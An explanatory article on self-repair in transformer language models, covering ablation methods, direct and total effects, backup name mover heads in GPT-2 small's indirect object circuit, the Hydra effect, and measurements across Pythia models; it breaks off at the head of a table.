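# Self-repair, backup pathways and redundant computation in transformers

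## Components, ablation and the two ways to measure importance

Self-repair is a behavior of transformer language models, the type of neural network behind current AI chatbots. When a researcher disables one part of the network while it runs, later parts change their output, and the model's answer gets worse by less than expected from the loss of that part. The effect matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, because the field's standard experiment is to disable a part and see how the answer changes.

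GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a well-studied example. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Three of its attention heads pick out that name and raise its score. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's margin in favor of the right name, which had been 2.57, changed by only 0.28. By this test, the heads are close to dispensable, even though they plainly write the answer. Explaining this result requires two measures of a part's importance, one for what the part itself contributes and one for how much worse the model does without it.

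### How a transformer arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore either shift the logits so that they average zero or use the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification and measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right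 name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Between the tokens and the logits runs the residual stream, a long list of numbers (a vector) that the model keeps at each token position. It starts out as an encoding of the token, and each layer then adds its output to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: later layers have access to whatever earlier layers have added, however far apart the two are. At the end of the network its content is a plain sum:

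final stream = token encoding + outputs of all components

"Component" here means anything that adds its output to the stream. The two most important kinds are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. In the example, the three heads work at the final word, "to", and draw on "Mary". An MLP layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a few thousand simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer.

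To turn the final stream into logits, a normalization layer divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, and the unembedding matrix then measures how far the result points in each vocabulary token's direction. Fixing the divisor at its value from the undisturbed run makes the remaining computation linear, so the logit of "Mary" splits into one term per component. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) computed these terms in models of three to four billion parameters, and the terms for all heads and MLP layers added up to within 0.05 of the model's actual logit.

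### Three ways to remove a component

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run. The output can't simply be left out, because a transformer has no null value for it, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. Suppose one of the three heads adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" in the sentence above.

Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. The head then adds nothing to "Mary" or to any other token.

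Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences of the same form but with other names. That average may still raise the scores of names in general, including that of "Mary" by perhaps 0.1, but it no longer raises "Mary" in particular.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produced on one other sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The head then raises the score of "Alice", even though the original sentence doesn't contain that name.

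Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest choice and the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a built-in constant. In their experiments, zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean and resample ablation avoid this by deleting only the information that varies across the chosen sentences and keeping what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies this property as the way to isolate one narrow task from, for example, general grammar. The choice of sentences therefore determines what is deleted. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because one name always occurs twice in ordinary task sentences, and an average over those would have preserved that information.

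McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, prefer resampling because every substituted value is one the network produces. A single draw is noisy, so they repeated each ablation with outputs from 15 other prompts and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the outputs first and runs the model once, on a value that may never occur in practice. Among other variants, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes substituting a constant that the experimenter tunes to do the least damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, regard zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated points on a single scale, because each removes some amount of the component's signal and that amount depends on the prompt.

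### Direct, indirect and total effect

The split of the logit into one term per component supplies the first measure of importance. A component's direct effect is its own term, meaning what its output adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. If c is the component's output and w is the direction belonging to the right token, with the fixed divisor already applied, then

direct effect = w · c

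One ordinary run of the model is enough to compute every component's direct effect. Ablation replaces a component's output c with another value c′, which changes its direct effect by w · (c′ − c). In zero ablation c′ is 0, so the change equals the direct effect with its sign reversed. In resample ablation c′ comes from an unrelated prompt and usually has little to do with the answer, so the change is close to this on average.

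The second measure, the total effect, requires a second run of the model. It is the whole change in the answer's logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. McGrath and colleagues take both measures from causal inference, along with the indirect effect, which is the component's influence on the answer through other components. Researchers isolate the indirect effect by keeping the component at its normal value and setting the components between it and the output to the values they take when the component is ablated.

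The two measures can differ widely. In the Mary-and-John task, some heads act at the second "John", where they detect that the name has already occurred. Their output can reach the final logits only if a later attention head carries it to the last word. These heads therefore have a direct effect of zero, even though the three name-copying heads depend on their output. A component at the end of such a chain has a large direct effect and little or no indirect effect.

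McGrath and colleagues found that, in a language model with seven billion parameters answering factual prompts, a layer's direct effect exceeded the total effect of ablating it for most prompts and most layers. They explain why one would expect a component with a large direct effect to have a total effect at least as large. Ablation removes the component's own term in the sum and may also deprive later components of something they use. This argument assumes that later components, on balance, pass along or build on what they receive. If some of them counteract the earlier output, or do more when it is missing, the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect.

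### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two measures into a number:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If nothing later in the network changed in response, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that later changes in the network made up for three fifths of the expected loss.

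Negative self-repair after removing a helpful component means that the logit fell by more than the component's own contribution, because later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it is the outcome we would expect from the naive argument. The signs reverse for a component that was lowering the right answer's logit. Removing it should raise the logit, and compensation makes the rise smaller than expected. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's case, and the others are made-up variations on it.

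| Direct effect before ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Later components do not respond |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the answer improves |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for the loss of a harmful component |

The formula reports a net figure. Suppose that after a head is ablated, some later heads contribute 0.3 less because they lose information they need, while others contribute 0.6 more. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.3, which hides both changes. It is also of little use for components that work only through others. If a head has no direct effect, the network has nothing to repair in this sense, and the formula returns the head's total effect. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation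 of their study.

The same accounting works for partial damage, and for several components at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of ten answer-copying heads in Pythia-410M, a small research model, at a much coarser numerical precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, so the output's logit difference should have fallen by the same amount if the rest of the network had not responded. It fell by 0.54. The remaining 1.16, about two thirds of the damage, is self-repair.

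### Circuits and the tests they must pass

Researchers use ablation results to help identify circuits. In a graph of the model, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a small subgraph responsible for a given behavior. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads. To run a circuit on its own, they ablated everything outside it and recorded the logits. Let F(C) be the average logit difference for circuit C run this way, and F(M) that of the full model M. They then applied three tests to a circuit.

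A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well alone as the full model does, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For their circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13 percent. Such figures depend on how the experimenter replaces the missing components. Oskin identified the components behind individual predictions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, kept only those, and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation, 5 percent under mean ablation and 3 percent under resample ablation. Zero ablation makes the circuit look better than it is because it also removes components that work against the predicted token, and much of what a model adds to the residual stream does this. When Oskin instead removed only the selected components, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points.

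A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running side by side, either of which suffices to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ is wrong about how the model works. Completeness is the test meant to catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should have similar results:

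|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it scores zero. The full model still has C₂ and answers correctly. The large gap shows that the proposed circuit left out C₂.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases by sampling. Other work, such as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), uses a single check, which removes the entire circuit from the model and measures how much of the ability remains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales this check so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means a lower completeness score is better. The single check catches the missing C₂, but it can miss a backup that relies on the circuit's early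 components, because removing the whole circuit also disables the backup.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other components such that, once K is removed, removing v as well makes a large difference. The definition removes K first because components can be redundant. In the circuit that combines C₁ and C₂, removing a piece of C₁ has an effect only after C₂ has been removed. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) states the idea more generally, defining a part of a model as relevant to a behavior if there is some ablated version of the model in which changing that part changes the behavior.

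Some later work uses stricter or looser versions of the test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits that break if any single component is removed from circuits that are the smallest possible. A circuit can have the first property without the second. For example, if one component raises the answer's logit and another lowers it by the same amount, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not.

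## Backup heads in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the Mary-and-John answer to three attention heads, but the model still produced the right name when they removed all three. This gave them a practical reason to go beyond faithfulness. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe the model's recovery as the first known example of self-repair. It is also unusually well understood, because researchers have identified both the heads that normally write the answer and many of those that compensate for their loss.

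### The task

Each test sentence has two clauses. The first names two people, and the second repeats one of them as the giver of an object and stops just before the recipient. The repeated name is the subject ("John") and the other is the indirect object ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 common first names, with either the subject or the indirect object named first. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time and gave it an average probability of 49 percent.

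One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. If GPT-2 small works this way, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

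### The circuit in three steps

Researchers label heads by layer and by number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads involved. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the routes from that head to a chosen destination, while all other heads kept their original outputs. When the destination is the final logits, this measures the head's direct effect on them. They then used the heads they had found as the new destinations and worked backward through the network.

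**Detecting the repeated name.** At the second "John", three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John", meaning that they give a large weight to information from that position. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) detect the repeat indirectly. Two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already recorded, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it, and the induction heads match this record to the second "John". Both groups of heads at the second "John" signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared.

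**Steering attention away from it.** Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last word, "to". What they write there lowers the attention that the next group of heads pays to "John". Their signal has two parts, the position of the repeated name and its identity. Wang and colleagues altered the two parts separately and found that the resulting logit difference was roughly

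logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. t is 1 if the identity is correct, 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name and −1 if it belongs to the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

**Copying the remaining name.** Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the last word to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the residual stream at the last word. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

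These groups account for 16 of the 26 heads. Two more, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The remaining eight are the backups. The circuit contains no MLP layers, although the task depends on them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but removing all of those layers together gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one, with a logit difference of −1.1.

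### Removing the name movers

Most of these groups contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had overlooked some name movers. To find out, they replaced the outputs of the three they had found with averages, all at the same time. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had previously made a slight positive contribution were now the main contributors. Among those that didn't already belong to another group, eight had an effect above a 2 percent threshold, and they named these backup name mover heads. They call the threshold arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

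The eight are a mixed group. In the intact model, they do the following at the last word:

| Backup heads | Where they attend | What they copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mainly the indirect object | The indirect object |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Both names about equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | Mainly the first mention of the subject | Mainly the subject |
| 9.7 | The second mention of the subject | The subject |

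Only half of them resemble the name movers. The others also copy names, but not selectively the right one.

Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond to the removal of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The heads in a layer all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so a change in one can't affect another in the same layer. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so their outputs stay exactly the same when all three are removed. Ahmad and colleagues left both heads out of a later experiment on this circuit for that reason. Their measured effect on the logits can still grow, because path patching includes routes through later MLP layers and because the final normalization layer rescales what the heads write. Of the other six backups, the four in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and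 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

Each backup head does little by itself. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, removed the name movers, and then removed six of the backups one after another. Each removal lowered the logit difference by between 0.12 and 0.42. Removing head 11.2 caused the largest drop, although it mainly copies the subject when the model is intact. They tested the other two backups, 11.9 and 9.0, with a different starting set, and each accounted for only 0.04. They suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they left its cause and mechanism open.

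### How complete the circuit is

The faithfulness test alone gives no reason to include the backups, because a circuit without them scores better. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit of 13 heads that omitted the backups, the negative heads and a few weaker members of the other groups. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46.

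In the completeness test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the results. They first chose heads at random, then took whole groups, such as all the name movers. The full model did much better than the 13-head circuit after these removals because it still had its backup heads. The 26-head circuit and the model gave similar results in every case.

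This evidence was encouraging but limited, since they drew only ten random sets out of about 67 million possible. In their third method, they searched deliberately for failures. Starting from an empty set, they drew ten heads at random from those still in the circuit, added the one that most widened the gap between circuit and model, and repeated this step. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, which is nearly as large as the gap between the intact model and one with no preference for either name.

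The sets the search found are hard to interpret. One contains two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). Another contains no name mover at all. Because the sets mix heads from different groups, they don't point to a particular missing component, whereas removing the name movers had pointed to the backups. The 13-head circuit did about as badly under the same search. Adding the backups therefore corrected the circuit's response to removing the name movers, but the circuit still failed to predict how the model responds when some other combinations of heads are removed.

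### How a backup head responds

An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each earlier position. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The query depends on whatever heads in earlier layers have added to the stream at the current position, so their outputs can change the weights.

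McDougall and colleagues found that the output of name movers reduces backup heads' attention to the copied name. Suppose that head 9.9 has copied "Mary" into the stream at the last word. A backup head in layer 10 computes its query from that stream, and 9.9's output makes the query match the key at "Mary" less well, so the backup head attends to "Mary" less and adds little to that name's score. Without 9.9's output, the match improves and the head attends to "Mary" more. Since the head copies what it attends to, this raises the name's score. No part of the network has to detect the damage, because the backup head's weights are the same in both runs and its attention changes only because its input does.

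Their evidence comes partly from the model's weights, without running any sentences. For 141 names, they calculated how much a name mover that copies one name would change a later head's attention score for each name, including the copied one. Then, for each attended name, they ranked all 141 copied names by how strongly each would draw the later head toward it. A median rank near 1 for the matching name means the later head attends to whatever name the name mover has copied, while a rank near 141 means it avoids that name. Backup heads tended to avoid the copied name, whereas negative heads attended to it more.

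It would be natural to assume that the backup heads respond to the prediction itself, that is, to how strongly the stream already favors "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested this by splitting a name mover's output c into two parts:

c = c∥ + c⊥

The first part, c∥, lies along w, the unembedding direction that the model uses to compute the logit for "Mary". The second, c⊥, is perpendicular to w, so w · c⊥ = 0 and the head's entire direct effect on the logit comes from c∥.

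If the backup heads depended on the prediction, c∥ should reduce their attention to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues deleted c∥ from the name movers' output as it entered the later heads' queries, while holding the normalization fixed. This made little difference to what most backup heads contributed. They also added scaled copies of head 9.9's output to the query input. Adding more of this output should reduce attention to "Mary", but adding only the part along the unembedding direction for "Mary" did not produce that pattern. Most of the signal must therefore lie in c⊥. McDougall and colleagues don't know what information it contains.

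A name mover's direct effect depends only on c∥, while its influence on the backups depends mostly on c⊥. Two heads with equal direct effects could therefore differ widely in how much compensation follows their removal. Measuring a head's importance by its direct effect alone would miss this difference.

### Removing the name movers and backups together

Gong and colleagues measured the circuit again in 2026, using a single sentence template and zero ablation, where Wang and colleagues had used 15 templates and mean ablation. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or 11 percent. The earlier figure was 5 percent, but the conditions were different, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

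In the new measurements, the three name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin directly in the intact model. Removing them would have reduced the margin by that much if nothing else had changed, so self-repair amounted to 2.24, or 89 percent of the expected loss. The eight backups together increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. That accounts for only about half of the repair, even in the example that gave backup heads their name. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads, including the two negative heads, rose from −0.77 to 0.39, which accounts for roughly the other half.

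An increase in a head's direct contribution doesn't prove that its output has changed, because rescaling by the final normalization layer also affects the contribution. To test the backups' effect causally, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin was 0.57 lower than when the backups were free to respond, so their response does support the answer. However, this effect is only about half the 1.11 increase in their direct contribution. Besides the rescaling, later heads compensating for the frozen backups could account for part of the difference.

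Removing the backups as well exposes how the two groups depend on each other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when each head is removed alone | Loss when all are removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. For a random set of the same size, Gong and colleagues found that the separate losses added up to about the joint loss. The table also shows that removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 while the name movers are present and 1.02 (1.30 minus 0.28) once they are gone. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would see eleven components of minor importance and could not predict the joint result from those measurements. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, similarly found that including terms for pairs of components gave more accurate predictions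 of how new interventions would affect a circuit in GPT-2 small.

About half of the margin remains even with all eleven heads removed, so other components must also contribute to it, either all along or in response to the removal.

### "Backup" as a role on one task

The eight backup heads are already active in the intact model, even on the task that defined them. The name "backup head" therefore doesn't fit them well, since it suggests a part that sits idle until something fails. Gong and colleagues found that, in the intact model, these heads attend from the last word to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 has a weight of 0.29 and contributes 0.07 to the margin directly. When the name movers are removed, its contribution rises to 0.21.

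Gong and colleagues also drew up a list of backups without removing any heads. They collected heads that attend to the indirect object and copy names, and ranked them by their direct contribution in the intact model. The top three were the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. After they excluded heads that came close to these in strength, five weak contributors remained. Three were on the original list of backups, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. On this evidence, name movers and many of the backups belong to one family of name-copying heads and differ mainly in how much they contribute on these sentences.

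The backups are also active on other inputs, even when no head has been removed. Wang and colleagues ran the intact GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, so that the model could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the name movers and backups wrote in favor of the correct next token, so their copying is not limited to names.

The evidence from ordinary text is less specific. McDougall and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction error rises when a head's direct effect is removed, and found that ten of the twelve heads in layer 10 had a larger effect than any head in layers 0 to 8 except 8.10. Four of those twelve are backups, so at least two backups substantially affect predictions outside the Mary-and-John sentences. This doesn't establish that they copy names there, but it fits Wang and colleagues' view that training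 is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, since heads that look interchangeable on one kind of sentence can still do different things on other text.

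## How much is repaired, measured by layer and by head

Backup heads were found in GPT-2 small, a small model, using one kind of sentence. That evidence is too narrow to estimate how common compensation is or how much of a typical loss it covers. Two studies measured this more broadly. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a seven-billion-parameter model during factual recall, and Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families running on ordinary text. In both studies, later parts of the network made up for much of the lost direct effect, but usually not all of it. The response to losing a middle layer was fairly regular, whereas the response to losing a single head varied widely from token to token.

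### Removing a layer while the model recalls a fact

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer model that follows the design of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They took their prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer. For example, the model should continue "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball".

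For each of 1,209 prompts, they took the token the intact model ranked highest and computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on that token's logit. They then ablated one layer by replacing its output at the last position with its output on another prompt, let the rest of the network run, and computed all the direct effects again. They repeated this for every layer. Since information flows only forward, the layers before the ablated one are unchanged, and any change in the direct effects of later layers is a response to the ablation.

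In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit by much more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, but admit that the comparison is loose because the network on average recovers less than it lost. Many MLP layers that had lowered the token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation.

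The Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, which weakens Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in every later layer and called the sum the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

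Suppose the ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and the combined contribution of the later MLP layers rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. The compensatory effect is nearly the same as self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's formula, except that self-repair also includes the rescaling by the final normalization layer, for which the compensatory effect has no separate term.

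### What happens at different depths

McGrath and colleagues found that the direct and total effects of ablating a layer were poorly correlated except in the late layers. The two would match if ablation removed only the layer's own contribution, but it also changes what later layers compute. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage even though the layer has almost no direct effect, because later layers use its output. Near the end of the network, a layer's total effect is mostly its direct effect, because few layers remain that could respond to its loss.

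Compensation is clearest in the middle layers. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the compensatory effect on a prompt from the layer's direct effect on that prompt. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was restored, which depends on the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean full compensation, and the slope was below 1 at every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

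Changes in attention accounted for much more of the compensation when an earlier layer was ablated than when a later one was. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the entire response came from MLP layers that lowered the token's logit less than they had before the ablation. The study's most regular case of compensation is therefore hardly a Hydra effect, if the term means that a later attention layer takes over.

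### Erasure and replacement in a toy model

A compensatory effect can come from a component that stops subtracting or from one that starts adding. To separate these possibilities, McGrath and colleagues used a model with one input u and two computed quantities. The first quantity, x, plays the part of the component to be ablated, and in the intact model it equals u. The second is the output:

y = x + f(x, u)

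The function f stands for everything later in the network that responds to x. McGrath and colleagues asked which choices of f would leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to 0, and gave two:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

They use "self-repair" here in a narrow sense, for a later component that takes over the job. Under the broader definition based on direct and total effects, both functions produce self-repair, so "replacement" is a clearer name for the second. With u = 3, the two work out as follows:

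| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacement, x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both cases x has a direct effect of 3, ablating it has a total effect of 0, and f rises by 3, so every measure of compensation introduced so far gives the same result. Under erasure, f is −3 in the intact model and cancels x, so the output never benefits from x. Under replacement, f is 0 in the intact model, so the output does benefit from x, and f rises to 3 to replace it when x is ablated. An experimenter can therefore tell the two cases apart by measuring f in the intact model.

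The Chinchilla model shows partial versions of both replacement and erasure. After ablation, attention layer 20 contributes more, which resembles replacement, and some MLP layers counteract the output less, which resembles erasure. Partial erasure alone could account for a figure like 70 percent. If x = 3 and f = −0.7x, the intact output is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, and ablating x lowers it to 0. The output falls by 0.9 instead of by x's direct effect of 3, so 70 percent of the expected loss is missing even though no component has taken over x's role.

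The replacement function can overcompensate under resample ablation. If the experimenter sets x to 1 instead of 0, f still supplies the full 3 and the output rises to 4, whereas erasure gives 0 for any value of x. A backup that responds to the absence of the right signal, whatever has replaced it, would therefore overshoot under some ablations and not others.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

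Ablating a whole layer removes many heads at once, and the network may respond to such a large disturbance differently than to a small one. Factual prompts are also a narrow sample of the text a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time on text from the Pile, a large and varied dataset used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for larger models such as Llama-7B. They tracked the token that actually came next in the text, whereas McGrath and colleagues tracked the token that the model ranked first.

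A plot of every head in Pythia-1B compares the head's average direct effect with the average change in the logit after resample ablation. Many heads fall between no compensation and full compensation, including some in the last layer. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalization layer can compensate for their loss.

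Averages over all tokens understate what a head does, because most heads contribute noticeably to the answer on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore selected, for each head, the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, or about 20,000 out of a million. On these tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all the model families they examined. The results thus describe self-repair where a head matters most for the next token, and provide little evidence about the other 98 percent of tokens.

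### Imperfect and noisy

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair imperfect because ablating a head still lowers the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount, averaged over many tokens. This agrees with the slopes below 1 in the Chinchilla model.

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair noisy because the average describes individual cases badly. No single percentage describes how much of a late head's direct effect the network restores, since heads in the same layer differ widely. Results for a single head vary just as much across tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 20.6 and 22.11, compensation was visible on average, but the points were widely scattered around that average. The later layers restored almost nothing on some tokens, while on others they added more than the head had contributed, so the model gave the right token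 a higher score without the head than with it.

Two of the four heads, 20.14 and 23.1, showed no clear relation between direct effect and change in logit. This is surprising for 20.14, which has a substantial direct effect on many tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the network may compensate for it almost completely. If it did so on every token, the logit would hardly change however much the head had contributed, and there would be no correlation. But wide scatter could also hide a correlation, even if the average repair were only moderate. Removing one head instead of a whole layer did not produce the cleaner relation between the two measures that Rushing and Nanda had hoped for.

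This scatter makes it hard to express self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and the logit rises by 0.04 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.05, or 500 percent. A few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the direct effect the normalization layer restores, they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100.

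Those limits can also make the average misleading. Suppose later changes restore 300 percent of the direct effect on one token and nothing on two others. The ordinary average is 100 percent, which looks like perfect repair. With the limits, the 300 percent counts as 100 and the average falls to 33 percent, which looks like a modest and steady effect. Neither average matches any of the three tokens. The 70 percent from the Chinchilla model is less affected, because it comes from a line fitted to all prompts, and prompts with a tiny direct effect have little influence on that line.

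### Heads that seem to have no backup

Rushing and Nanda also mention that, in their experience, the network does not seem to compensate for the loss of previous token heads and induction heads. They call this exception anecdotal and give no measurements for it. These heads let a model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and in the indirect object circuit they help to detect the repeated name. Rushing and Nanda guess that a model may rely on dedicated heads for work it has to do on almost any text.

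The paper's formula is poorly suited to testing the remark because it counts only direct effects, and previous token heads work mostly through other heads. It would show no repair even if another head completely took over the previous token heads' role. A fairer test would measure whether the model can still copy.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to such a test. The study used only the model's weights to estimate how strongly each pair of components can pass information to each other, then sorted the attention heads into communities. One community contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers from the indirect object circuit. Ablating it destroyed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from earlier text, so the heads outside the community could not take over. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's remark but doesn't confirm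 it, because the ablated group contained more than the induction heads. Any backups for those heads may well belong to the same community and have been ablated with them.

### The same damage in models of different sizes

The most detailed newer measurements come from Gupta and colleagues, who reused the Mary-and-John task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size.

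Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest name-copying heads from each model. The share of the lost contribution that the network restored fell from about 80 percent in the smallest model to about 29 percent in the largest. But the ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model, so removing them did not damage the models equally.

They therefore adjusted the ablation to the model. They set heads to zero in order of their contribution, and where necessary only weakened the last one, until the direct loss was close to a common target of about 0.86. That is about a fifth of the logit difference in the intact models. They fixed these choices on 1,000 prompts and measured the outcome on 2,000 new ones:

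| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the logit difference | Share restored | Net change in other heads |
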